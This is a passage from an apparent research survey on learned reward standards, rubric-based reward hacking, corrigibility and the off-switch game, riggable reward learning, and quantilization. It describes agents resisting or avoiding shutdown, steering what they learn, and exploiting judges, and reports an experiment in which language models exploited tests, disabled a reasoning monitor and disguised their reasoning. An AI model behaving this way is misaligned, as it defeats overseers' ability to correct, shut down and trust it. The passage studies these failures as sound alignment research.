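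An early experiment suggests why the principles need training. Liu and colleagues tested two models on two benchmarks, using principles the models wrote themselves. Accuracy fell slightly in three of the four cases and rose from 59.1% to 64.0% in the fourth. When they kept only the principles that had led to correct scores, accuracy rose in all four cases, reaching 68.0% in the fourth. The filter relied on the correct answers, so the result shows that useful principles exist but not that a model can recognise them unaided.

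The training also grades principles only by the ranking they produce, so a bad principle that happens to favour the right answer gets the same reward as a good one. Similarly, a grader can invent an error in a proof and still give the proof the right score. Liu and colleagues added a meta reward model that estimates whether a set of principles and the critique based on it are correct. The system writes several sets and uses these estimates to help decide which sets' scores to combine.

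Principles like these are close to rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge checks one by one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces rubric rewards to Constitutional AI, a method that guides training with one fixed set of general principles. Later systems use a separate rubric for each request, and several revise the rubrics as the model improves. These include *EvoRubric* (2026), the similarly named *EvoRubrics* (2026), *RARE* (2026) and *MetaRubric* (2026).

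| System | What leads to a new criterion | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| *EvoRubric* | Reward for criteria that are valid, separate good answers from bad and agree with other proposals | The base rubrics, the grader and the model that checks criteria |
| *EvoRubrics* | Reward for criteria that separate answers, cover different qualities, help to improve answers and stay close to prepared rubrics | The prepared rubrics |
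| *RARE* | An old criterion no longer helps to separate answers | The number of criteria and the maximum score for each |
| *MetaRubric* | Mistakes in the model's answers | The intended requirements of the first rubric |

Replacing old criteria makes sense because a criterion that every answer meets gives the model nothing to learn from. If every answer to a hotel request names a hotel, checking whether each one mentions road noise is more informative. But a criterion can separate answers without being relevant, such as "mentions a swimming pool" when the guest can't swim. This risk is a good reason to keep new criteria close to the original rubric, though doing so also limits how far the system can depart from a rubric that was wrong.

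More specific rubrics may not be better standards for judging answers. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) reports that during training, the share of criteria that were only labels fell from 20.9% to 9.9%, and the share that gave specific expected values rose from 10.1% to 18.0%. The rubric for a problem about the area of a rectangle, for example, came to include the actual equations. This probably makes partial credit easier to check, but the paper notes that the figures describe the form of the rubrics and don't directly measure how well they separate good answers from bad.

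It is similarly uncertain how to reward a critic, a model that comments on another model's answers. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) compares three options, all of which rely on a judge's verdict. The first scores the comment alone, so it could reward sensible advice that doesn't help. The second scores only the improvement in the revised answer, so it could credit a comment for an improvement the comment didn't cause. The third scores the comment and the revision together.

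Criteria can also come from human critiques, which carry more information than a choice between two answers because they also give the reasons for the choice. *EnGRICH* (2026) turns people's critiques into reusable criteria, then uses those criteria to judge a reward model's critiques on data where people gave only a final preference. It reports consistent improvements on seven reward-model benchmarks.

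### Asking people which value is wiser

People can also say directly how values should rank. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) collects such judgments in a structure called a moral graph. Each point in the graph is a value, and an arrow from one value to another means that most participants who considered the pair thought the second was wiser in a particular context.

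Klingefjord and colleagues define a value as a set of things a person attends to when making a choice and cares about for their own sake. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may check that it is open and that it feels intimate, but only the intimacy reflects a value. One value is wiser than another in a context if a person who has learned to choose by the first no longer needs the second. This may be because the first clarifies what was important about the second or balances it with other concerns.

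The study involved 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions that a user might put to a chatbot:

- A Christian girl is considering an abortion and asks what to do.
- A parent asks how to make a ten-year-old who refuses to do homework behave.
- Someone asks what weapons the rioters of January 6th used.

GPT-4 interviewed participants about what the chatbot should consider in its reply. If they began with a slogan, it asked about choices they had made and what they had paid attention to. The interview produced a written value for 97% of participants. Participants then read three short stories that GPT-4 had written about fictional people who moved from one value to another, and said whether each person had become wiser. The median participant took 15 minutes.

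The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle. To find the winning values, Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, an algorithm designed to rank web pages, which passes support along the arrows. Suppose 40 out of 50 people judge A wiser than B, and 10 out of 15 judge D wiser than A. If each arrow counts equally, PageRank with its usual settings gives D 47% of the total score, A 34% and B 18%. D ranks above A despite having far fewer direct votes, because A's support passes on to D.

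This is meant to let less common but wiser values rise. On the abortion question, people who had had or considered an abortion most often expressed the value "informed autonomy". As more participants contributed, its position improved under PageRank but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. This is an encouraging sign that the method can surface relevant experience, although it is only one value on one question.

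Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented by the process, 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair position in the graph, and 70.3% said they had learned something about other people's values. Participants chose values from other questions as wise for their own question about as often as values from the same question (38.3% and 38.2%), so the values seem to apply beyond the cases that prompted them.

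The stories are the weakest part of the design. GPT-4 wrote them to make each change of value look like a gain in wisdom, so participants may have been responding to a persuasive story. Showing other participants an equally persuasive story about the opposite change would help measure this effect. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge the risk of bias from the model, and they don't know how well the method would work in very different cultures. They also left about 4% of conflicts unresolved and had not yet trained a model on the graph at publication.

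Unlike the other systems, the graph uses new evidence from people about how values should rank. It resembles Armstrong's use of meta-preferences, except that it combines judgments from many people. But the designers chose the definition of "wiser", the majority rule and PageRank, and participants could not revise these.

### Telling a better standard from a closer fit

A learned loss will usually look better by the outer loss that trained it, so researchers need other evidence to know whether it is a better standard. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a useful way to describe the problem:

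judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

The bias may favor long answers or answers that contain self-praise. If training mainly increases the bias term, the score rises but the answers don't get better. This is reward hacking, a case of Goodhart's law in which a model exploits flaws in its reward.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) looks for reward hacking by having a stronger judge from a different model family score the same answers every 20 training steps. Suppose the training judge's average rises from 0.60 to 0.80, while the stronger judge's rises from 0.55 to 0.60. The initial gap of 0.05 may just mean that the training judge is more lenient, but its growth to 0.20 suggests that the model has learned to exploit that judge. If both judges favor long answers, however, both averages may rise together and the gap won't reveal the problem. The researchers also point out that the stronger judge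 isn't ground truth.

By this test, most of these systems have shown that they can fit a fixed target more closely. That can be very useful, as it was for the household agent: task success alone was too rare a signal to train it well, and the learned formulas gave it more guidance towards the same goal. *DeepSeekMath-V2* has somewhat better evidence of an improved standard, because experts checked the final proofs separately. The moral graph may contain a better ranking of values than its designers could have written, but participants' approval can't establish that a model trained on it would behave better.

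The difference matters most when the outer loss leaves something out. An assistant that learns its loss from complaints can get better at avoiding them without learning anything about guests who are too polite to complain.

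## What follows when the top level stays fixed

Every learner described so far keeps at least one rule that it never revises, such as the outer loss M in nested learning. A machine that is uncertain about people's values has a reason to let them correct it, and their corrections might make up for mistakes in the rule. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues, however, that such a machine would defer to people only while it expected to learn more from them. Once it had learned everything its rule let it learn, it would stop deferring, and any error in the rule would remain. Yudkowsky calls this the problem of "fully updated deference".

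### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the hopeful view a mathematical form. A robot aims to do what is best for a person but is unsure how good its planned action is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off. Switching off is worth 0.

Suppose the hotel assistant plans a non-refundable booking at a lighthouse. The booking is worth 4 to a guest who likes lighthouses and −6 to a guest who doesn't. The table gives the expected value of booking right away and of asking first.

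| Assistant's probability that the guest likes lighthouses | Book immediately | Ask a guest who is always right | Ask a guest who is wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.00 | 2.80 | 2.34 |
| 90% | 3.00 | 3.60 | 3.18 |
| 99% | 3.90 | 3.96 | 3.56 |
| 100% | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.60 |

If the guest is always right, asking is never worse than booking immediately. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this in general. Write U for the value of the planned action and Δ for the robot's incentive to wait, which is the value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative. With a person who is always right,

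Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0) }

In the first row, Δ is the smaller of 2.8 and 1.8. Δ can't be negative, for the same reason that free information can't make a rational decision worse on average.

With a guest who is sometimes wrong, the assistant asks at first but stops once it is more than about 93% sure. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

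Δ = σ² × (average slope) − |μ| × P(correction)

The slope measures how quickly the person becomes more likely to allow the action as its value rises. A correction occurs when the person overrides the robot's best guess. As the robot learns, σ² shrinks, and so does the first term. The second term remains as long as the person might override the robot by mistake.

Designers could keep the robot unsure on purpose, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes it less useful, especially when it has many options. A robot is also sometimes right to ignore people. In one of their examples, a driverless car is taking a toddler to preschool, and it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch. A robot's confidence is worrying when it exists only because the robot's rule for learning is wrong.

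### An error that survives the evidence

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) models the robot's uncertainty as an opening move by Nature, which draws the action's value from a probability distribution. The robot can learn the value drawn, but neither player can change the distribution.

Suppose that, in the assistant's feedback model, guests who like lighthouses leave without comment after 80% of lighthouse stays, and guests who dislike them do so after 40%. An employer sent one guest to three lighthouses, and the guest disliked all three but was too polite to complain. Each silent stay doubles the odds the assistant gives to the guest liking lighthouses, so three stays raise its probability from 70% to 95%, and further silence would raise it more. The assistant then books a fourth lighthouse without asking.

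The assistant's developers now offer to install a feedback model that allows for politeness, which would make the assistant ask before booking. The assistant can only assess this offer using its present beliefs, under which booking immediately is worth 3.49 and asking first is worth 3.39. It therefore expects the new model to leave the guest slightly worse off. Under the guest's real values, booking immediately is worth −6 and asking first is worth −0.6.

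Yudkowsky argues that this is hard to avoid in any agent of this design. The agent has reason to defer to people only if their behaviour is a good guide to their values. But in that case it can do better by watching them, learning their values and then acting alone. If some uncertainty remains that no evidence can resolve, the agent will act on the average of the remaining candidates, just as if it had a fixed value function. An agent that can foresee this has a reason to avoid being shut down even before it has finished learning.

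*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the point with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. It would have good reason to ask people about colours, but it would never ask whether they want paperclips, because they do under every hypothesis it considers.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, put the same kind of error into a game with a shutdown button. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a family of games in which a machine tries to maximise a human's reward without knowing what it is.) In Carey's game, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is a fact about the human's values that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases the programmers have made a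 sign error, and the machine believes that the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ. It then prefers the risky action whatever θ is, because 2 and 54 are both greater than 1, so learning more about θ can't change its choice.

The sign error and θ = 1 occur together in 5% of cases, which lowers the expected value by 2.5. No other case yields more than 2, so the game's expected value is negative whatever the human does. Carey then tried several remedies.

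| Remedy | What happens |
|---|---|
| The human can order a shutdown, and the machine treats the order as evidence | A faulty machine ignores it, and the expected value stays negative |
| The programmers hard-code obedience to the order | The human can earn 0.9 on average |
| The same, but the machine can avoid the place where the order works | A faulty machine avoids it, and the expected value is negative again |
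| The machine gets a large reward for shutting down | It shuts down even when it has no fault, and the human gains nothing |
| The machine gets the reward it would have expected had it carried on | This works if avoiding the button costs the machine a little, and fails if avoiding it pays a little |

Carey concludes that a shutdown command should depend on as little as possible, such as one small, verified module, rather than on an entire prior and reward function being right. An off switch is meant to work when the rest of the design has failed.

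### How fragile deference is

Even without a sign error, the guarantee of the off-switch game depends on details. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL agent shuts down when it should under a list of conditions. Among them are that the human never asks for shutdown needlessly and that the agent knows what the human has observed. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* relaxes the game's assumptions one at a time. ("Corrigible" is the usual word for a machine that lets people correct it or shut it down.)

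Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and the agent has two possible actions. It proposes the first, and the human tells it to shut down. The agent infers that the first action is bad but the second might be good, so it stays on, does nothing for a round and then proposes the second. Giving the human a third answer, "wait", solves this particular problem. Asking also takes time. A household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug would be too slow to be useful, so a useful one will sometimes act without asking.

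The post describes the way these agents fail as somewhat reassuring, because they mostly pause or gather information and seldom carry out the plan they were told to stop. This seems to depend on the learning rule being sound, since Carey's faulty machine goes ahead and loses 50.

A reader replying to the post offers the best defence of uncertainty about values. The agent can behave well even when people are irrational, provided that its model of how people act on their values is correct and its prior gives some probability to their true values. In the polite guest example, the assistant could have given a 20% probability to guests who never comment, whatever they think.

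| Silent stays | Probability that the guest likes lighthouses, ignoring politeness | Probability, allowing for politeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 95% | 85% |
| 5 | 99% | 84% |
| 10 | 99.96% | 77% |

With the broader model, the probability never reaches 93%. After many silent stays it falls back towards 70%, because the assistant infers that this guest would have been silent anyway. So the assistant keeps asking, and the guest can correct it.

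Yudkowsky doesn't dispute that if designers could write a prior that reliably led from the available evidence to people's real values, they could build a machine with that prior. He also thinks such a prior may be far simpler than a direct description of the values. The disagreement is about whether anybody can write it, and Skalse and Abate's results on mild misspecification support those who doubt it. A broader prior doesn't solve the problem by itself, because opposite values can fit the same behaviour, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed. In the example, the designers had to think of polite guests in advance.

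The reader who defended a well-specified model also points out that a CIRL agent is corrigible at only one level. People can correct its beliefs about what they value, but not how it forms those beliefs. The reader wants corrigibility at every level and doubts that anyone has the mathematics to define it yet.

### Steering what one will learn

A machine that acts while it learns can influence what it is taught, so letting people change the rule while the machine is running is not as simple a solution as it seems. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) identifies two properties that a learning process needs to prevent the machine from steering it.

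A learning process here is a rule that gives the probability of each reward function, R, after any complete history of actions and observations. It is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on the environment, μ, so that the history matters only as evidence about which environment the machine is in:

P(R | history) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | history)

A learning process is unriggable if, from any point in the history onwards, the expected value of the reward function the machine learns is the same whatever policy it follows.

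Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. An unriggable process need not be uninfluenceable, but there is always an uninfluenceable process, on a large enough set of environments, with the same average reward functions and therefore the same optimal behaviour.

In the main example, a child choosing between banking and medicine asks one parent and treats the answer as final. Being a successful banker is easier, so the banker's reward function gives 10 and the doctor's gives 1.

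| What the child believes about the parents | Property of the learning process | Why |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | Uninfluenceable | Asking either parent reveals the same fact |
| Their answers are independent, and each is equally likely | Unriggable but influenceable | The average is the same either way, but the choice of parent can change the answer |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable | The child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask |

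In the last case the child asks the mother, even if asking her lowers the reward by 1 under both reward functions, because 10 − 1 is still more than the 1 from asking the father. Yet asking her is then worse for both a future banker and a future doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process can lead to a guaranteed loss like this once its reward functions are suitably relabelled.

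An unriggable learning process can still give a program an incentive to manipulate its reward function. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and its reward function rewards winning with that colour. Before the toss, the program can reverse the reward function so that it will score by losing. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the program will choose the reversal.

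Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a small grid with a father, a mother, money for the banker and a stethoscope for the doctor. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. They compared a standard agent, which learned from whichever parent it asked first, with one whose reward function was fixed to what the mother would say if asked. They counted the mother's answer as correct.

| Parents' answers | What the standard agent does | Value by its own reckoning | True value | True value for the other agent |
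|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Walks to the mother, then back to the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Unknown and independent | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Unknown, but they agree | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the second row, the agent can predict that either parent would say "doctor". It avoids asking because it can keep an even mixture of the two reward functions until somebody answers. The hotel assistant, by contrast, does ask for ratings, but only from guests it has just refunded, because it expects their answers to suit it.

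The second agent used a counterfactual, which can make any learning process uninfluenceable. An agent told to maximise the reward function that somebody will write in an envelope in an hour can write its own function there. But it gains nothing by tampering with the envelope if the instruction refers to what somebody would have written had the agent never been switched on.

This protection has a drawback, though. Armstrong and colleagues expect almost any process that people can modify while it runs to be riggable, so designers who want an uninfluenceable one have to settle a great deal in advance, even the definitions of "asking" and "parent". Whatever they settle then becomes a fixed rule of the kind Yudkowsky worries about. If the mother is wrong about careers, the counterfactual agent will follow her advice and have no way to discover the mistake.

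### Making a goal that accepts changes

It may be possible to let people change the rule without giving the machine a reason to steer them. Recent literature treats this as part of the shutdown problem, whose exact requirements are still in dispute. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) compares an early version, whose requirements include that an agent repair its own safety measures, with a narrower one, under which the agent must neither prevent nor cause the pressing of its shutdown button. The paper proposes requiring only suitable behaviour in specified circumstances, and would let an agent encourage its own shutdown if its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe.

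Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, offers a construction that turns almost any goal into one that accepts changes. It first gives the agent the ability to refuse any update at no cost. Each action a now comes in two versions, a₀, which refuses updates, and a₁, which accepts them. The agent then receives a new reward for each choice:

new reward = Q(s, a₀) + δ if it accepts updates, and Q(s, a₀) if it refuses

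Q(s, a₀) is the total reward the agent could expect, under its original goal, from taking action a in state s while refusing updates. The bonus δ is small and positive. The agent considers only this immediate reward and receives it before the action takes effect, so it gains nothing by protecting its goal or tampering with its reward afterwards.

Suppose a robot receives a reward of 10 for reaching a target and loses 1 per step. The direct route takes four steps, but halfway along there is a 50% chance of a shutdown request. A six-step detour passes a button that disables such requests. Let δ be 0.1.

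| Choice | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refusing shutdown | 6 | 6.0 |
| Direct route, accepting shutdown | 2 | 6.1 |
| Detour to the button, refusing shutdown | 4 | 4.0 |
| Detour to the button, accepting shutdown | 4 | 4.1 |

The original robot refuses to shut down. If its designers only forbid refusal, it takes the detour. The transformed robot goes straight to the target and accepts a shutdown request if one comes. It has no reason to steer people towards an easier goal, because its reward never includes the reward it would get from a later goal.

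Hudson proves that the new goal is corrigible whenever the original goal places no intrinsic value on what goal the agent has. Judged by the original goal, the agent also does as well as before until someone requests an update, and no corrigible goal does better. The comparison assumes that agents who take the same action cause the same results, even if their goals differ.

In one grid test, the agent had to disable an unauthorised shutdown signal but leave the authorised one alone. The transformed agent usually did this, while agents trained by the standard methods almost never did. In another, picking unripe fruit under supervision triggered a change of goal. The transformed agent behaved most like the intended policy. An agent with a large reward for accepting changes came close, but it sometimes ignored ripe fruit beside it and went looking for supervised fruit to have its goal changed.

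Hudson also gave three language models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo, programming tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. The instructions warned that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it found that they intended to cheat. These are the averages for the three models.

| Behaviour | Goal of passing the tests | Same goal, with the option to disable the monitor | Transformed goal |
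|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited the tests | 91.7% | 87.0% | 92.2% |
| Disabled the monitor | 0.0% | 73.4% | 1.0% |
| Tried to disguise their reasoning | 16.2% | 17.3% | 0.1% |

The fall from 73.4% to 1.0% is large, but the models received the transformed goal only as an instruction, so the test measures how well they follow a description of it. Whether training on such a goal would produce the same behaviour is still untested. The models also cheated as often as before, because the transformation makes a goal easier to replace but does not improve it.

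The transformation has a weakness that one would expect from Carey's games. If the parts of the shutdown button were worth 3 to the robot, the detour would be worth 7 under the original goal and 7.1 after the transformation, and the robot would dismantle the button for its parts. Hudson acknowledges that agents may prevent shutdown as a side effect, and recommends making it at least slightly disadvantageous for them to disrupt the channels for updates. Designers must also decide which channels count and who may use them. A legitimate request may look the same as one obtained by deceit.

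This design requires developers to get less right in advance than one in which the agent is merely uncertain about values. A transformed agent with a bad feedback model has no incentive to stop its developers from replacing it. But someone has to notice the error first, which could take a long time if the guest never complains.

### Uncertainty at every level

A machine could also be uncertain about the rule itself, about how to act on that uncertainty, and so on upwards. Philosophers and economists recognize the same regress in people. A person unsure which moral theory is true might follow the most probable one or weigh them all, and may be unsure which to do. Some philosophers stop the regress by holding that at least one norm applies to everybody, whatever they believe about it. This fixes the top level, as designers of learning machines usually do.

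Lipman's *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (1991) studies the regress for people who find it hard to work out the best choice. Suppose someone can take either $100 or a bet that pays $200 if a particular 500-digit number isn't prime and nothing if it is. They know the rule and can see the number, but they don't know which option is worth more. They could guess, do the calculation or buy a book about faster methods. Choosing among these is another hard decision, and there are several ways to think that one over too.

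Let O be a set of options, U(O) the person's uncertainty about them, and D(U(O)) the options that are available once every way of reducing that uncertainty is included. The regress ends at a fixed point, where

O = D(U(O))

and there is nothing left to add. Going up one level at a time, even for ever, may not lead there. At each level the person can investigate only the levels below. Once all the finite levels are in place, a new procedure becomes possible, which investigates something new at level 1, then something new at level 2, and so on without end. It belongs to no finite level, so the set of options grows again.

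Lipman therefore continues the sequence through the transfinite ordinals, which extend counting past infinity. The sequence reaches a fixed point as long as there is some limit on how much of the person's uncertainty a single computation can draw on. The economist uses these levels to build a complete model, and the person doesn't have to work through them. At the fixed point, the model includes every way of reconsidering, so the economist can assume without contradiction that the person takes the option that seems best. The proof doesn't show how to construct the fixed point, and it takes the person's perceptions as given, however inaccurate they are.

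Philip Trammell obtained a similar result for uncertainty about norms. Suppose the assistant is choosing between a lighthouse, equally likely to be worth 0 or 1 to the guest, and an inn that is certain to be worth ⅓. The assistant gives a probability of one half to each of two theories. Under the first, an option is worth its expected value. Under the second, which is more cautious, an option is worth the average of its expected value and its worst possible value. At each further level, the assistant applies both theories to the answers from the level below.

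| Level | Value of the lighthouse by the expected-value theory | Value by the cautious theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.313 |
| 3 | 0.344 | 0.328 |
| 4 | 0.336 | 0.332 |

The gap shrinks by three quarters at each level, and both columns approach ⅓. The lighthouse and the inn are therefore equally good, although the two theories disagree about this at every finite level. Trammell proves that the values always converge under these conditions:

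- The agent considers finitely many theories, and each of them gives an answer in every case.
- A small change in the values that go into a theory produces only a small change in its answer.
- The same theories apply at every level, with the same probabilities.
- When the theories disagree about an option, its value lies strictly between their lowest and highest answers.
- All the values are on one numerical scale.

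If the hierarchy continues past the finite levels, as Lipman's does, the second and third conditions are unnecessary.

The fourth condition is the most doubtful, because it rules out uncompromising theories, such as one that judges options only by their worst case. Suppose the lighthouse has a 99% chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth 0, while the inn is certainly worth 0.0001. At every level, the assistant gives 99% to the expected-value theory and 1% to the worst-case theory. The expected-value theory rates the lighthouse at 0.99 on the first level, 0.98 on the second and 0.97 on the third. By level 917 it rates the lighthouse below the inn, because of a theory with a probability of only 1%. If the assistant also gives some weight to a theory that judges options only by their best case, the values never converge.

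Trammell's fifth condition requires every level to share a scale. Without it, the agent may rescale the values between levels, and William MacAskill constructed a case in which this makes two options swap places at every level forever. An agent that satisfies all the conditions still relies on fixed assumptions, because it must be certain of the conditions themselves. Trammell accepts that such certainty may be rare.

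Convergence also doesn't make the answer correct. In the example of the lighthouse that is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1, one assistant might start with 90% confidence in the expected-value theory and another with 10%, with the rest on the cautious theory. Both satisfy every condition. The first assistant's value for the lighthouse converges to 0.45, and the second's to 0.26. The inn is worth ⅓, so the first books the lighthouse and the second books the inn. They have the same evidence about the guest and differ only because their designers gave them different starting probabilities. Going up more levels can't reveal which is right, because the hierarchy takes in feedback from people only at the bottom level. Demski's single learner for all the levels is meant to close this gap.

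## One learner for every level

Recursive quantilization is Demski's attempt to build a learner that people can correct at every level, from the choice of a hotel to the rules for judging rules. It uses a single population of candidates instead of a separate learner for each level, and any candidate can help choose the next ones. The selection is mild because Demski doesn't expect anyone to write a perfect standard at any level.

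### Choosing from the top tenth

A quantilizer is a mild optimiser with three inputs. The value function, V, ranks the options. The safe distribution, S, gives the probability of each option under some process that people trust to avoid disasters, such as the choices of careful humans. The fraction, q, sets how hard the quantilizer optimises. The quantilizer keeps the highest-ranked options that together make up a fraction q of the probability in S, then picks one at random.

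Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the idea, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. Suppose the hotel assistant has a record of 1,000 different bookings by careful travel agents. One booking was for a fake hotel that took the guest's money, and the hotel's invented reviews give that booking the highest score.

| How the assistant chooses | Chance of booking the fake hotel |
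|---|---|
| Copies the agents (q = 1) | 0.1% |
| Picks from the top tenth (q = 0.1) | 1% |
| Picks from the top hundredth (q = 0.01) | 10% |
| Always takes the highest score | 100% |

With q = 0.1, the assistant picks from the best 100 bookings. It will usually do better than the agents did, but with a somewhat higher risk. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that a quantilizer never makes an option more than 1/q times as likely as it was in S. So a quantilizer with q = 0.1 causes, on average, at most ten times as much harm as relying on S itself, even if V leaves that harm out entirely. Taylor showed that quantilizers are optimal among strategies that limit harm in this way.

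Carey splits true performance into U, the reward that designers wrote down, and I, the part they left out. The guarantee depends on how good or bad I can be. If I is never positive and averages at least −k over the trusted demonstrations, a quantilizer's expected performance is at least its expected U minus k/q. If the missing part could be very good but only slightly bad, either copying the demonstrations or maximising U gives a better guarantee than quantilizing. If it has no limit in either direction, only copying has a guarantee.

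Carey also tested quantilizers on three tasks with flawed rewards. A car that should have driven to a finishing line received reward for moving right, a hopping robot received reward for leaning forward, and a pinball player could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. In all three, ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the flaw, and the quantilizers did better by the true standard. Quantilizers also did much better than copying people in the hopping task, with q = 0.01, but somewhat worse in the other two, including pinball, the only task covered by the guarantee.

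Quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games, according to MIRI, and they depend heavily on the choice of S. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that as designers adjust q, performance seems to improve while the risk rises, until the system fails, possibly all at once.

An agent that settles for good enough might still build a maximiser to do its work. MIRI answers that a quantilizer would avoid this if S marked such delegation as bizarre. But *Embedded Agency* argues that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds another agent. In Demski's scheme, the outer procedure does the quantilizing, so no candidate has to choose to preserve it.

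### Candidates that choose candidates

In *Learning Normativity*, each candidate has four parts: an output (such as a hotel booking), a value function, a safe distribution and a fraction. Demski calls these candidates UTAAs, for "unified type for all arguments". The value function ranks whole candidates, and the safe distribution also covers them. A candidate is really a short program or neural network that can produce the four parts, because a table with a score for every possible candidate would be too large to store.

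To choose a new candidate, the system does the following:

1. It draws three candidates at random.
2. It takes the value function from one, the safe distribution from another and the fraction from the third.
3. It quantilizes with these inputs, which produces one new candidate.

Repeating this many times gives a new distribution of candidates, and the system can draw the next three from it. The calculation forms a tree in which a single candidate after ten rounds depends on 3¹⁰, or 59,049, draws from the starting distribution.

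The process stops when the distribution no longer changes. Demski calls this a stationary distribution, by analogy with Markov chains, in which each state is drawn at random with probabilities that depend on the previous state. Adding another level of selection would then make no difference, so the system has in effect included every level. The user draws one candidate and books its hotel.

In a toy version, every candidate is either careful or hasty, and a new candidate is careful when at least two of the three that chose it were careful. If p is the share of careful candidates in one round, the share in the next is 3p² − 2p³.

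| Rounds | Careful candidates, starting from 60% | Careful candidates, starting from 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 65% | 35% |
| 2 | 72% | 28% |
| 4 | 90% | 10% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.2% |

One population becomes entirely careful and the other entirely hasty, and both results are stationary. A population can therefore approve of itself and still be bad. Jérémy makes the same objection more generally, arguing that nothing guarantees that processes that examine themselves will all reach the same conclusions about norms.

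Demski proposes steering the process by learning about the starting distribution. Every stationary distribution has at least one starting distribution that leads to it, namely itself, so uncertainty about where to start can cover every possible result. When people give feedback against a candidate, the system lowers the probability of the starting distributions that tend to produce it. *Learning Normativity* gives no formula for the size of the change, but a simple rule would multiply each starting distribution's probability by the share of its results that people accept. Suppose the two starting distributions in the table are equally likely at first, and people reject hasty candidates after four rounds. The probability of the better one then rises from 50% to 90%.

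The system has to consider whole starting distributions because candidates affect one another. In a Markov chain, a 60–40 mixture of two starting points leads to a 60–40 mixture of their results, but in the toy version, the same mixture of careful and hasty candidates becomes a population with no hasty ones.

### Feedback at each level

The attraction of the model is that feedback at any level becomes an update on the same candidates.

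| Subject of the feedback | Example | What the system checks in each candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | "That booking was a mistake" | Whether it makes this booking |
| Values | "Quiet matters more to me than the view" | Whether its value function agrees |
| Safe distributions | A record of careful agents' bookings | How well its safe distribution fits the record |
| The loss that scores safe distributions | "Mark down any that include unlicensed hotels" | How its value function scores other candidates' safe distributions |
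| The loss that scores losses | "Don't trust a rule that looks only at star ratings" | How its value function scores other candidates' value functions |
| Reasoning | "Don't choose hotels by who is least likely to complain" | Whether its value function marks down code that reasons in this way |

A candidate's value function ranks other candidates, including all their parts, so the part that scores hotels also scores ways of scoring hotels. The model therefore includes meta-value learning without a separate learner. For example, feedback on the loss for safe distributions changes which safe distributions remain after the second-to-last round, which changes the range of hotels in the last round. People could also give feedback about safe distributions over safe distributions, and so on without limit.

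This approach requires an enormous amount of computation. Unless somebody finds a better algorithm, the only way to work out what a starting distribution leads to is to build a large tree from it and run that tree many times. The system would have to do this for every starting distribution it considers.

### What the 2020 model could not correct

Demski thought the model went a long way towards learning at all levels without a perfect loss, but found two serious faults in it.

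The worse fault is that the system translates feedback into updates by a fixed rule, of the kind it was supposed to do without. Suppose the designers count the word "weird" against a booking. The candidates may later learn from other data that this guest calls anything unusual "weird", and may use that to interpret the guest's other remarks. The system will still count every "weird" against the candidates that made the booking, because the translation happens outside them. Demski called the model's learning to learn "somewhat limited/shallow" because learning to interpret evidence better doesn't change how the system responds to the feedback itself.

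The other fault is in the starting distribution. Suppose many of the starting candidates secretly favour one hotel chain. They could select successors that look harmless but contain a subtle bug that sends guests to that chain. These successors would select others like themselves, and the original candidates would disappear. If people later discovered this and gave feedback against the original candidates, it would have no effect, because the stationary distribution would no longer contain them.

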